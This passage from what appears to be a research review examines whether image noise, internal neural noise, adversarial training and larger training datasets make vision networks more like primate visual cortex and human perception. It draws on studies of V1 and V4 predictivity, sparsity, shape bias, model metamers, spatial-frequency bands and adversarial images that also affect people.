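Similarity to V1 is an awkward measure of learning. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that untrained networks often match V1 as well as trained ones do, or better. The study compared networks with human brain scans as the networks learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. Standard training removed 90% of a network's similarity to V1 in the first pass through the data, but increased its similarity to a brain area that responds to objects. A network may therefore score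 low on V1 similarity only because it has learned its task.

### Robust networks and macaque V1

Kong and colleagues repeated the comparison between robustness and V1 predictivity with 40 networks and a different set of recordings, from 166 macaque neurons. They used the same weak attacks as Dapello and colleagues and found a similar correlation, 0.77. They also looked for more specific similarities to V1.

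One of these was the eigenspectrum, which describes how the variance in a population's responses spreads across dimensions. To find it, researchers record the responses to many images and identify the direction in which the responses vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. In V1, the variance along the nth direction is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α close to 1. The first directions mostly reflect coarse features of the image and the later ones fine detail. With 1,000 directions, the last 900 would hold 31% of the variance if α = 1, but 70% if α = 0.5.

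An earlier theory from Stringer's group links this exponent to robustness. If α is below 1, so much of the response depends on fine detail that a tiny change in the image can change the response by an arbitrarily large amount. Kong and colleagues found an exponent of at least about 1 in macaque V1, as Stringer's group had in mice, though their 166 neurons are too few to determine its exact value. Adversarial training raised the exponent in every layer of a ResNet50 and a ResNet18, but the exponent stayed well below 1.

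They also used 1,000 striped patches to measure which stripe widths each network's units preferred. Ordinary networks had too many units that responded best to very fine stripes. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with V1, an ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.763 and an adversarially trained one 0.817. For ResNet18 the scores were 0.771 and 0.790, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated samples of units.

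The table shows how each kind of similarity correlated with accuracy under attack across the 40 networks. The two columns differ in the regression method used to find the layer most like V1.

| Similarity to V1 | Partial least squares | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Neural predictivity | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Preferred stripe widths | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Eigenspectrum exponent | 0.36 | 0.16 (not significant) |

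The link with the eigenspectrum is weak and depends on the method, but the evidence supports the other two links. But V1 predictivity does not keep rising with robustness. When Kong and colleagues raised the L2 limit used in adversarial training, predictivity improved up to a limit of 0.5 and then levelled off.

The 14 robust networks in this study came from four training methods, none of which relies on random noise for robustness. Three of the methods train on perturbations chosen to harm the network's performance. The fourth, which produced only one of the networks, penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This method is the closest to training with noise, because Bishop showed that small image noise also acts as a penalty on a gradient. Kong and colleagues also cite a study by Yin and colleagues in which adversarial training and training with Gaussian image noise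 both made networks less sensitive to fine-grained noise. Noise might therefore make a network more like V1 in the same way, but Kong and colleagues did not test this.

### Sparse activity and V1-like receptive fields

The clearest case of noise producing brain-like structure comes from a simpler network. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units to reconstruct CIFAR-10 images from copies with added Gaussian noise. After training, only a small share of the units responded to any one image. Cortical activity is sparse in the same sense, with an estimated 15% of the brain's neurons firing at any moment.

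Bishop's small-noise formula does not predict this. When researchers add his gradient penalty to the loss directly, the network does not become sparse. Bricken and colleagues therefore avoided the approximation and calculated what noise of any size does to a rectified linear unit with total input z. If the unit's incoming weights are w, image noise with standard deviation σ gives z a standard deviation of s = σ‖w‖. They found that training with noise rewards three properties:

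1. **A wide margin around the threshold.** The unit cuts off noise that would take it below zero, so noise raises its average output and distorts the reconstruction. If s = 1, the average rises by 0.40 when z is at the threshold, by 0.08 when z is one unit away on either side, and by less than 0.01 at two units. Units should therefore be clearly on or clearly off.
2. **Sparsity.** A unit that is on passes noise to the output, and one that is off blocks it. With s = 1, the average squared error is 0.96 for a unit at z = 2 and 0.006 for a unit at z = −2. Units should therefore be off unless the reconstruction needs them.
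3. **Specialised weights.** Two active units with similar weights receive similar noise, so their errors add up. If the weights are identical, the summed error has four times the variance of one unit's error, compared with twice if the errors are independent. Each unit should therefore respond to a different feature.

Larger weights cannot reduce the effect of image noise. Instead, the units learned strongly negative biases, which keep them off by default, and weights that make them respond strongly to a few common image features.

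Many of these features resembled those that neurons in the visual system detect. Some units developed striped receptive fields like the Gabor filters used to model V1, while others developed center-surround receptive fields like those of cells in the retina. The resemblance was clearest with fairly strong noise (σ = 0.8) and increased as training continued.

The sparsity remained when the researchers gradually reduced the noise to zero and continued training. In a version that classified images using features from another trained network, 66% of units were active without noise in training, 55% with noise of 0.1 and 45% with noise of 0.3. Accuracy was slightly higher with either amount of noise (94.3%) than without it (93.4%). This supports the learning claim, since the noise left a lasting change in how the network represents images.

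All the receptive fields came from networks with noise added to the images rather than to internal layers. Bricken and colleagues argue that image noise realistically models the random arrival of light at the retina, but it does not represent the much larger variability that arises in cortex. When they added noise only deeper in a three-layer network, the earlier layers learned very large weights, amplifying the signal to overcome the noise as the theory predicts. In small language models, however, adding noise before certain inner layers produced sparse activity, and the share of active units in one layer fell from 18% to 2%.

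A 2011 model by Yan Karklin and Eero Simoncelli, which Bricken and colleagues discuss, comes closer to modeling neural noise. It had internal noise and a penalty on activity, which would discourage amplification. It too developed V1-like receptive fields, and more noise shifted them from stripes towards center-surround spots.

There are reasons to be cautious about the resemblance. Bricken and colleagues judged the receptive fields by eye and did not compare them statistically with recordings. Gabor-like filters also appear in networks without noise, including AlexNet and models that penalise activity directly, so noise is only one of several ways to produce them. Noise also did not benefit every kind of network. In a convolutional network, training with noise lowered accuracy on new images from 82% to about 62%, even when followed by further training without noise.

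Bricken and colleagues make no claim about adversarial robustness, because both noise and sparse activity can cause gradient masking. Their experiment connects noise to brain-like structure but doesn't show that either one makes the network more robust to adversarial attacks.

*From Images to Perception* (2025) adds some evidence about how much noise is useful. It trained a network modelled on the early visual system to reconstruct images, then compared the network's responses with people's judgements of image distortions. The two matched best at the stage corresponding to V1. Moderate noise, blur and sparsity improved the match, but too much made it worse.

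### Robust networks and later visual areas

If robustness and resemblance to the brain had a common cause, they should correlate in later visual areas too, but the evidence there is mixed. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) tested 38 networks on recordings from three macaques in V4, an area between V1 and IT. They fitted each network's units to responses to pictures of objects, then predicted responses to new pictures of objects and to synthetic abstract patterns.

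An ordinary ResNet50 predicted responses with a correlation above 0.6 at 85% of recording sites for natural pictures, but at only 38% for the patterns. More robust networks predicted responses to natural pictures better, but robustness did not correlate with predictivity for the patterns. Accuracy on corrupted images did not correlate with predictivity for either kind of picture.

Most adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 still predicted V4 better than the ordinary version for both kinds of picture. Predictions were best after training with perturbations of intermediate size and got worse with larger ones. Adversarial training may therefore improve the match with V4 through something other than robustness.

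Ren and Bashivan also found that networks with almost identical scores for a site could make very different predictions for individual images. Two networks with similar scores may therefore represent images differently, and a network with a high score may likewise represent them differently from the brain.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, avoid part of this problem by ignoring activity that is irrelevant to a task. Their method has three steps:

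1. For two categories, such as cars and planes, find the direction in a network's or brain's activity that best separates them.
2. Score each image by its position along that direction, which shows how car-like or plane-like its representation is.
3. Correlate the scores from two networks or brains across images within each category.

Qian and colleagues compared recordings from V4 and IT in two monkeys, who saw 3,200 images from eight categories, with 43 ordinary networks and nine adversarially trained ones. A high correlation between a network and the recordings means that the same cars are ambiguous in both, as well as that both distinguish cars from planes.

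| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Ordinary networks with monkeys | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained networks with monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks much more like one another but no more like the monkeys. This would be expected if a strong constraint pushes networks towards a shared solution that differs from the brain's. Braun and colleagues' theory of parameter noise has a similar implication. However, Qian and colleagues compared only the layer just before each network's final classification, and they averaged the recordings over 50 presentations, so their result does not concern neural noise itself.

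Other methods favour robust networks. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) identified which image a person had seen by matching their brain scans to representations from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. An adversarially robust version of CLIP matched the scans better than the original. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that use a network to design images that control the activity of neurons in monkey cortex. Adversarially trained networks give stronger control than ordinary ones. Reznik and colleagues point out that such control requires only a partial correspondence between network and brain, which would also explain why Qian and colleagues' stricter test gives a different result.

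### Networks trained to match neural data

Researchers can also reverse the experiment by making a network more brain-like and checking whether it becomes more robust. They usually train the network both to classify images and to make one of its layers respond to images as a brain area does. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) reviews the main attempts. In 2019, Zhe Li and colleagues trained a network to imitate mouse V1, which made it more robust to random noise and adversarial attacks. In 2022, Dapello and others matched a network to recordings from monkey IT. This made the network more robust to attacks and its behaviour more human-like.

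In a 2020 study, Callie Federer and colleagues trained a network to imitate monkey V1, which improved its accuracy and made it less sensitive to wrong labels in the training data. But the gains were similar when they replaced the recordings with random numbers that had similar statistics, or assigned the real responses to the wrong images. Here, the network benefited from having a second goal, not from information about how V1 represents particular images. The random numbers were targets for the network to imitate, so the study is not evidence about internal noise.

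Jain and colleagues tested whether later areas provide more specific information. They matched three layers of a small network to monkey V1, V4 and IT, then tested it on 19 types of corruption. The best of three matching methods significantly improved accuracy on four of them (fog, frost, low contrast and altered colour saturation). Shuffling the neural data made this network significantly worse on nine types, so the content of the recordings mattered. The gains are modest, and the network classified only about 45% of unaltered images correctly. Noisy front ends usually make networks worse at handling fog and low contrast, which suggests that matching neural data improves robustness in a different way.

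*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained to match human brain scans from seven visual areas. Matching later areas made networks more robust to white-box attacks than matching V1 did. Networks trained to match random signals or shuffled scans were less robust, so in this case the gain came from information in the scans.

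They then asked why the matched networks were more robust. Kong and colleagues had suggested that the visual system resists small perturbations by ignoring fine detail. The matched networks did rely less on the finest detail, and more on very coarse patterns and a band of medium detail that people need to recognise objects. Across the networks, reliance on the medium band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness.

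Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by scrambling all the detail outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images. This made networks rely more on the medium band, as intended, but also made them less robust. Biasing networks toward coarse patterns improved robustness slightly, though much less than matching them to brain scans did. Neither change made the networks' representations much more like those in the scans.

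Reliance on medium detail predicted robustness almost perfectly across a set of networks, but increasing that reliance directly in the experiment made networks less robust. This result is a reason for caution about the correlation between V1 predictivity and robustness that led to VOneNets. That correlation is weaker, and the VOneNet without noise already shows that a network can have high V1 predictivity without much robustness.

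Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness depends on the geometry of the responses. They had earlier found that matched networks group images of the same category into more compact clusters, which are easier to separate. Internal noise might encourage the same arrangement, since a network has to keep its categories apart despite the noise. Dapello and colleagues' speech network is consistent with this idea, because training with noise made its later layers limit the effect of perturbations even after the noise was turned off. They did not use neural recordings to test whether that geometry also resembles the brain's.

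## Comparisons of noisy networks with human perception

A network can predict average responses in visual cortex well and still recognise a dog by details that no person uses. Researchers show people and networks difficult or specially constructed images and compare their answers to find out whether both rely on the same features. Most of these experiments used image noise. Only a few included a network with internal noise, so this work provides less evidence about neural noise than about noise in general.

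### Recognising objects through noise

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision*, tested whether training with image noise makes a network see more as people do. They mixed photographs from 16 categories with noise according to

T = w · S + (1 − w) · N,

where S is the photograph, N is the noise and w is the photograph's share of the mixture. In one kind of noise, every pixel varied independently. The other kind looked like clouds, because it had the same balance of coarse and fine patterns as natural photographs. The table shows the value of w at which people and standard networks classified half of the images correctly, so lower is better.

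| | Pixel noise | Cloud-like noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Eight standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People needed much less of the photograph than networks did. They also coped better with pixel noise than with cloud-like noise, whereas the networks showed the opposite pattern. Independent pixel noise should be easier, since a system can remove much of it by averaging over neighbouring pixels, but the standard networks apparently had not learned to do this.

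The researchers then took VGG-19, a standard network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on the 16 categories, using clean images and images with either kind of noise. It outperformed all 20 people on both kinds of noise and, like them, now performed better with pixel noise than with cloud-like noise.

A network can outperform people without resembling them, so a second experiment compared the two on individual images. Each photograph gradually emerged from pixel noise until the observer felt able to name the object. Across more than 700 photographs, the noise-trained network's thresholds had a correlation of 0.53 with the human ones. The correlation was 0.24 for a control network that had the same amount of extra training, but only on clean images. Noise in training therefore raised the share of variance explained from about 6% to 28%. The average thresholds of two groups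 of ten people had a correlation of 0.94. Group averages agree more closely than two individuals would, but the gap between the network and people is still large.

Observers also painted over the parts of each image that had helped them. On nearly clean images, both networks relied on much the same regions as people, but on noisy images only the noise-trained network did. In *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, Thompson (2021) points out that several researchers doubt the type of method used to find the regions the networks relied on. Thompson adds that a study with two kinds of noise can provide little evidence about how people cope with other distortions.

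Finally, Jang and colleagues scanned the brains of eight people as they viewed 16 objects, each shown clean and in both kinds of noise. For each visual area and each network layer, they measured the similarity between responses to every pair of images. From the fourth layer onwards, the noise-trained network matched the brain better than the control did, both in early visual areas and in areas that respond to objects. But two thirds of the images contained noise, which the control network had never learned to handle. The result therefore mainly shows that a network able to recognize objects in noise resembles a brain that can do the same, not that noise training changed how the network represents ordinary photographs.

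Training with noise hardly altered the network's first layer but made the middle and later layers much more robust. The noise-trained network also did better on real photographs of vehicles in bad weather. Jang and colleagues suggest that people also acquire some of their robustness through experience, which would mean that the useful noise is in the world rather than in the neurons. They note that children get much better at recognising objects in pixel noise between the ages of three and five.

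### Shape and texture

Researchers test whether a network relies on texture or, like people, on shape by showing it images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture, and it averages 96% in people.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, trained a ResNet50 on images with the kind of Gaussian noise used to train diffusion models. They tested it on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, for which they had answers from 90 people. They also measured error consistency, which shows whether a network and a person make mistakes on the same images more often than chance would predict. If two observers are each right on 90% of images,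 chance alone would make them both right or both wrong on 82%. If the actual figure is 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, their error consistency is 0.5.

| ResNet50 | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| Image noise in training | 57% | 57% | 0.24 |
| Image noise in training and testing | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |

The middle row is better evidence about learning than the rise from 21% to 78% that Jaini and colleagues emphasise. Noise during the test hides fine texture, so it can push a network towards shape regardless of what the network has learned. It also made the network less accurate and its mistakes less like people's. With noise in training only, shape bias still rose to 57% and accuracy did not fall, so the noise must have changed which features the network uses. Error consistency also improved, but only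 slightly.

The researchers had tried this experiment because Imagen, a text-to-image diffusion model from Google, had a shape bias of 99% when used to classify images. To classify an image, they added noise to it, used the model to restore it as "a bad photo of" each possible object, and chose the object whose restoration came closest to the original. They suspected that learning to remove noise teaches a model to ignore fine texture. Across 60 models, those that did better on blurred images also tended to have a higher shape bias (r = 0.59).

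However, Parti, a text-to-image model that builds images piece by piece instead of removing noise, had a shape bias of 92%. Noise is therefore not the only way to make a model rely on shape. Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that generative training, the amount of data and the language part of the models might also contribute.

### Gradients that look meaningful

Another way to see what a network has learned is to alter an image step by step to raise the network's score for some class. With a standard network, the result looks like a grainy version of the original, but with an adversarially trained network it starts to look like the chosen class. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) asked whether networks made robust by adding noise to images behave the same way.

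They applied randomized smoothing to a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5. At each step in altering a photograph, they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies, and they allowed a total change of L2 norm 40. For a photograph with 150,528 values, this is about 26 brightness levels per value, far more than in a normal attack.

The altered images showed recognisable parts of the chosen class, much like those from an adversarially trained network. Using noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the procedure scattered features of the class across the image, while with 1.0 it tended to produce a single coherent object. Images made from scratch were less convincing, and one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes.

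This suggests that image noise can lead a network to features that people recognise. But Kaur and colleagues presented example pictures and did not ask people to identify them. Their main experiment also added noise both during training and when calculating gradients, so some of the improvement could come from averaging the gradients rather than from what the network learned.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers some theory behind the effect. It shows that training with Gaussian image noise includes an objective that aligns gradients, and takes this as a sign that robust classifiers learn partly what generative models learn. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have gradients that look meaningful to people, which made them considerably more robust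 to attacks. However, meaningful gradients do not guarantee robustness, as the defeat of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence showed.

### Model metamers

Adversarial attacks test whether a network reacts to changes that people ignore. Model metamers can test the reverse, whether a network ignores changes that matter to people. A model metamer is an image that produces almost the same activity in one layer of a network as a natural image does, although the two may look completely different to people.

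A network can pass a robustness test and still fail a metamer test. Suppose a network classified images only by their average brightness. It would be robust, because a tiny perturbation could hardly change its answer. But random static with the right brightness would be a metamer for a photograph of a dog, even though people would not see a dog in it.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for many networks in three steps:

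1. Show the network a natural image and record the activity A of one layer.
2. Start from random static and adjust its pixels by gradient descent, so that the layer's activity A′ approaches A. The quantity to reduce is ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖.
3. Keep the result only if A′ matches A far better than the activity for unrelated images does, and if the network gives both images the same label.

People saw each metamer for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Metamers from the early layers of standard networks were easy to recognise because they closely resembled the original images. Those from the last layers mostly looked like static, and people did little better than guessing. Results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained on repainted photographs to make them rely on shape. A higher shape bias therefore does not ensure that a network ignores only what people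 ignore.

#### Robustness without human-like invariance

Adversarial training made metamers much more recognisable. Control networks trained with random perturbations of the same size did not show the same benefit. This was only a weak test of image noise, because larger noise might have helped.

The researchers ran a similar control with internal noise in speech-recognition networks. They perturbed the output of a fixed model of the cochlea, where Dapello and colleagues had added noise in 2021. Adversarial perturbations at this stage made the metamers easier for people to understand than perturbations of the sound wave did. Random perturbations of the same size again did not have this benefit, though the same reservation about their strength applies.

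The most direct evidence on brain-like noise comes from a comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet. VOneAlexNet had the V1 front end, with internal noise during training. LowpassAlexNet had no noise, but blurred its activity slightly before each reduction in resolution to prevent aliasing, in which fine detail turns into false coarse patterns. The two networks were about equally robust to adversarial attacks, and both were more robust than ordinary AlexNet. But the 20 people tested recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often than VOneAlexNet's, and other networks also recognised LowpassAlexNet's more often.

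Two networks can therefore be equally hard to fool but differ greatly in how well their invariances match those of people. This counts against treating the robustness of VOneNets as a sign that they see as people do. The difference does not show that internal noise makes a network less human-like, because VOneAlexNet also had fixed V1 filters and lacked the blurring. A comparison of VOneAlexNet with the same network trained without noise is missing.

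LowpassAlexNet's advantage was also limited to intermediate layers. In the last layers, its metamers were hardly more recognisable than usual. No network that Feather and colleagues tested had late-layer metamers as recognisable as natural images.

Across 26 image networks, those more robust to attacks had more recognisable metamers (ρ = 0.73), but mainly because the adversarially trained networks did better on both measures. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not significant. The recognisability of a network's metamers also did not correlate significantly with how well the network predicted recordings from V1 or later visual areas.

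#### Features shared between networks

If people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Much of a network's invariance is therefore peculiar to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiar invariances. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tested this idea by matching the late layers of several networks at once. The resulting metamers could look natural and recognisable, while those of single networks remained unrecognisable. This result did not require noise, and it fits the view that features shared by many learners are more likely to be shared with people.

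Metamers also depend on the search that produces them. Gradient descent starting from static finds only some of the images that a network treats as equivalent. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched without gradients and found other images that the late layers of standard networks treat as equivalent to the originals. Other networks recognised these images far more easily than metamers, even though the images were further from the originals. Unrecognisable metamers prove that a network ignores some things that people notice, but they may exaggerate how much its features differ overall from those people use.

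### Frequency bands

People and networks also use different levels of detail to recognize images. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured this with critical-band masking. They added noise containing only a narrow range of spatial frequencies to low-contrast photographs and measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. If noise at some frequency interferes with recognition, the observer must be using detail at that frequency. The networks were not trained on this noise.

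The researchers tested 14 people and 76 networks with noise in seven bands, each one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide. People used a band only one octave wide, as they do when reading letters. The networks used bands 2.3 to almost 6 octaves wide, with the highest frequency 5 to 63 times the lowest. The networks included a VOneNet, so a noisy V1 front end was not enough to produce the narrow human band.

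Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. The width, position and sensitivity of the band together explained 51% of the differences in shape bias between networks. But stronger adversarial training made networks more robust and widened their bands, making them less like people's. Adversarial training also makes metamers more recognisable, so a single change to training can make a network more human-like in one respect and less so in another.

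#### A narrow channel from V1 onwards

*An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans to look for the origin of the narrow band. Ten people viewed photographs with the same kind of band-limited noise, and the study followed the signal from V1 through V2, V3 and V4 to ventral temporal cortex, which responds to objects and faces. In each area, it measured which noise frequencies produced a response and which made it harder to tell from the brain activity what image the person was seeing.

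The range of noise that produced a response widened from about 2 octaves in V1 to 5 in ventral temporal cortex. But the range that interfered with identifying the image stayed at about 2 octaves, close to the study's behavioural figure of 1.5 octaves for people. Halving identification accuracy also took eight times as much noise power in ventral temporal cortex as in V1. The researchers propose that V1 sets this interfering range and later areas gradually remove noise within it.

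They also argue that the narrow band reflects a limit of the visual system, not the content of natural images. An ideal observer would use all the frequencies that carry information, and networks come closer to doing this than people do. People and networks use different bands in the same photographs, which favours the constraint explanation over the environment explanation. However, the constraint is a filter, and the experiment did not test whether it is related to neural noise. The participants were also watching a dot at the centre of the screen instead of trying to recognise the objects.

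Making a network rely on the same band of detail as humans may not make it more robust. When Shao and colleagues tried to make networks rely more on medium detail, the networks became less robust.

### Perturbations that sway people

If people and networks share features, a perturbation that fools a network should have some effect on people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that perturbations designed to fool a group of networks made people less accurate when they saw the images only briefly. To test whether any extra clutter would do the same, the researchers also added the perturbations upside down, which preserved their overall statistics but broke their relation to the image. The flipped perturbations did not have the same effect.

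Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that even subtle changes to an image can influence people's judgments of it. In one task, people saw two versions of a picture and had to choose which looked more like a cat, although neither showed a cat. The researchers had perturbed one version to make networks classify it as a cat and the other to make them classify it as a truck. In a talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, put the bias in people's choices at 2 to 3% for a perturbation size of 2. Larger perturbations had larger effects.

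So people have some sensitivity to the patterns that networks use. But forced-choice tests can detect a sensitivity that has almost no influence on normal recognition, and a bias of 2 or 3% is tiny compared with the effect of such perturbations on standard networks.

Forced choices can also make people and networks look more alike than they are. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often guess how a network would label strange images, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined this kind of agreement and attributed much of it to people using colour and other superficial cues to make educated guesses from a few possible answers. Agreement fell nearly to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and answers.

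#### Robust networks as guides

Perturbations from robust networks affect human perception much more than those from ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations from an ordinary ResNet50 with those from three adversarially trained versions. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. The largest perturbations had an L2 length of 30, or about 20 brightness levels per color value.

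Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. With perturbations from a network trained against perturbations of length 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real picture from that category, with the same limit on the total change, had no such effect. The results were similar for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

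This is strong evidence that adversarially trained networks use many of the same features as people, but weaker evidence that people are as easy to fool as networks. An average change of 20 brightness levels is large enough to add visible parts of another animal, so someone who answers "bird" may be describing the altered picture correctly. Perturbations also had to be about twice as strong for people as for a separately trained robust network to cause the same level of disruption.

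Perturbations from the network trained against a length of 3 were more effective on people than those from networks trained against lengths of 1 or 10. More robustness therefore does not always mean more features in common with people.

None of these experiments used a network made robust by noise. Gaziv and colleagues' procedure could also be applied to a VOneNet and a copy trained without noise. If internal noise leads networks to learn features that humans share, perturbations from the noisy network should sway people more than those from the copy. The pictures that Kaur and colleagues produced make this plausible for image noise, but the metamers of VOneAlexNet give reason to doubt it for internal noise.

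### More data instead of noise

People's robustness might instead come from seeing far more of the world than a network trained on ImageNet does. If so, a network trained on enough data should become more human-like without any neural noise. Jaini and colleagues' comparison includes several networks trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet set.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
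|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |
| ViT-L, larger version of ImageNet | 42% | 73% | 0.21 |
| ViT-22B, 4 billion images | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one text prompt per class | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 text prompts per class | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| Imagen, used as a classifier | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |

ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, was more accurate than people on these images and had a high shape bias. It was an ordinary classifier, without a model of V1 or its noise. Its error consistency was slightly higher than the 0.24 that ResNet50 reached when trained with image noise. The two models differed much more in accuracy, since training with noise raised ResNet50's accuracy by only one percentage point.

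More recent evidence strengthens the case for data. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that web-scale training sets already contain many blurred and digitally damaged pictures, so the usual corruption tests no longer measure how a network copes with something new. The researchers designed new distortions and collected 11,400 answers from people in a laboratory. The best networks matched or outperformed the best human observers. Neural noise is therefore unnecessary for recognising distorted objects as well as people do.

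However, networks could match people's accuracy without using the same methods. Error consistency between people and networks on the new images ranged from 0 to 0.4, so some networks made mistakes on quite different images from people. In the table above, ViT-L was trained on far more images than ResNet50 and was much more accurate, but its errors were no more similar to people's. Even the best model, Imagen, was much less consistent with people than people were with each other.

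Some of the apparent likeness also depends on how researchers test the network. The same CLIP network's shape bias falls from 80% to 57% when it compares each image with 80 descriptions per class instead of one. A nearly perfect shape bias can also coexist with other shortcuts. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that diffusion classifiers depend more on an object's background than a CLIP model does and are more easily misled by shortcuts involving size and order, though they were better at attaching attributes to the right objects.

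The metamer experiments are another reason not to equate robustness with human-like features. Feather and colleagues included networks trained on very large datasets and found no correlation between robustness to unusual images and the recognisability of metamers (ρ was about −0.17 on both benchmarks). The 2026 study of the narrow channel suggests that large models may become robust in a different way from the brain, by learning to give a noisy image the same representation as a clean one. In ventral temporal cortex, a weak response to the noise remains alongside the response to the object.

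These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of data, because the largest networks also differ from ResNet50 in size, architecture and training method. Web-scale data also contains noise, since it includes many naturally degraded images, and diffusion models train directly on noisy images. None of the studies in this group measured robustness to white-box attacks, where internal noise has its clearest benefit. To compare the effects of internal noise and data fairly, researchers would have to vary each separately in the same network, then test it with strong attacks and compare it with people.
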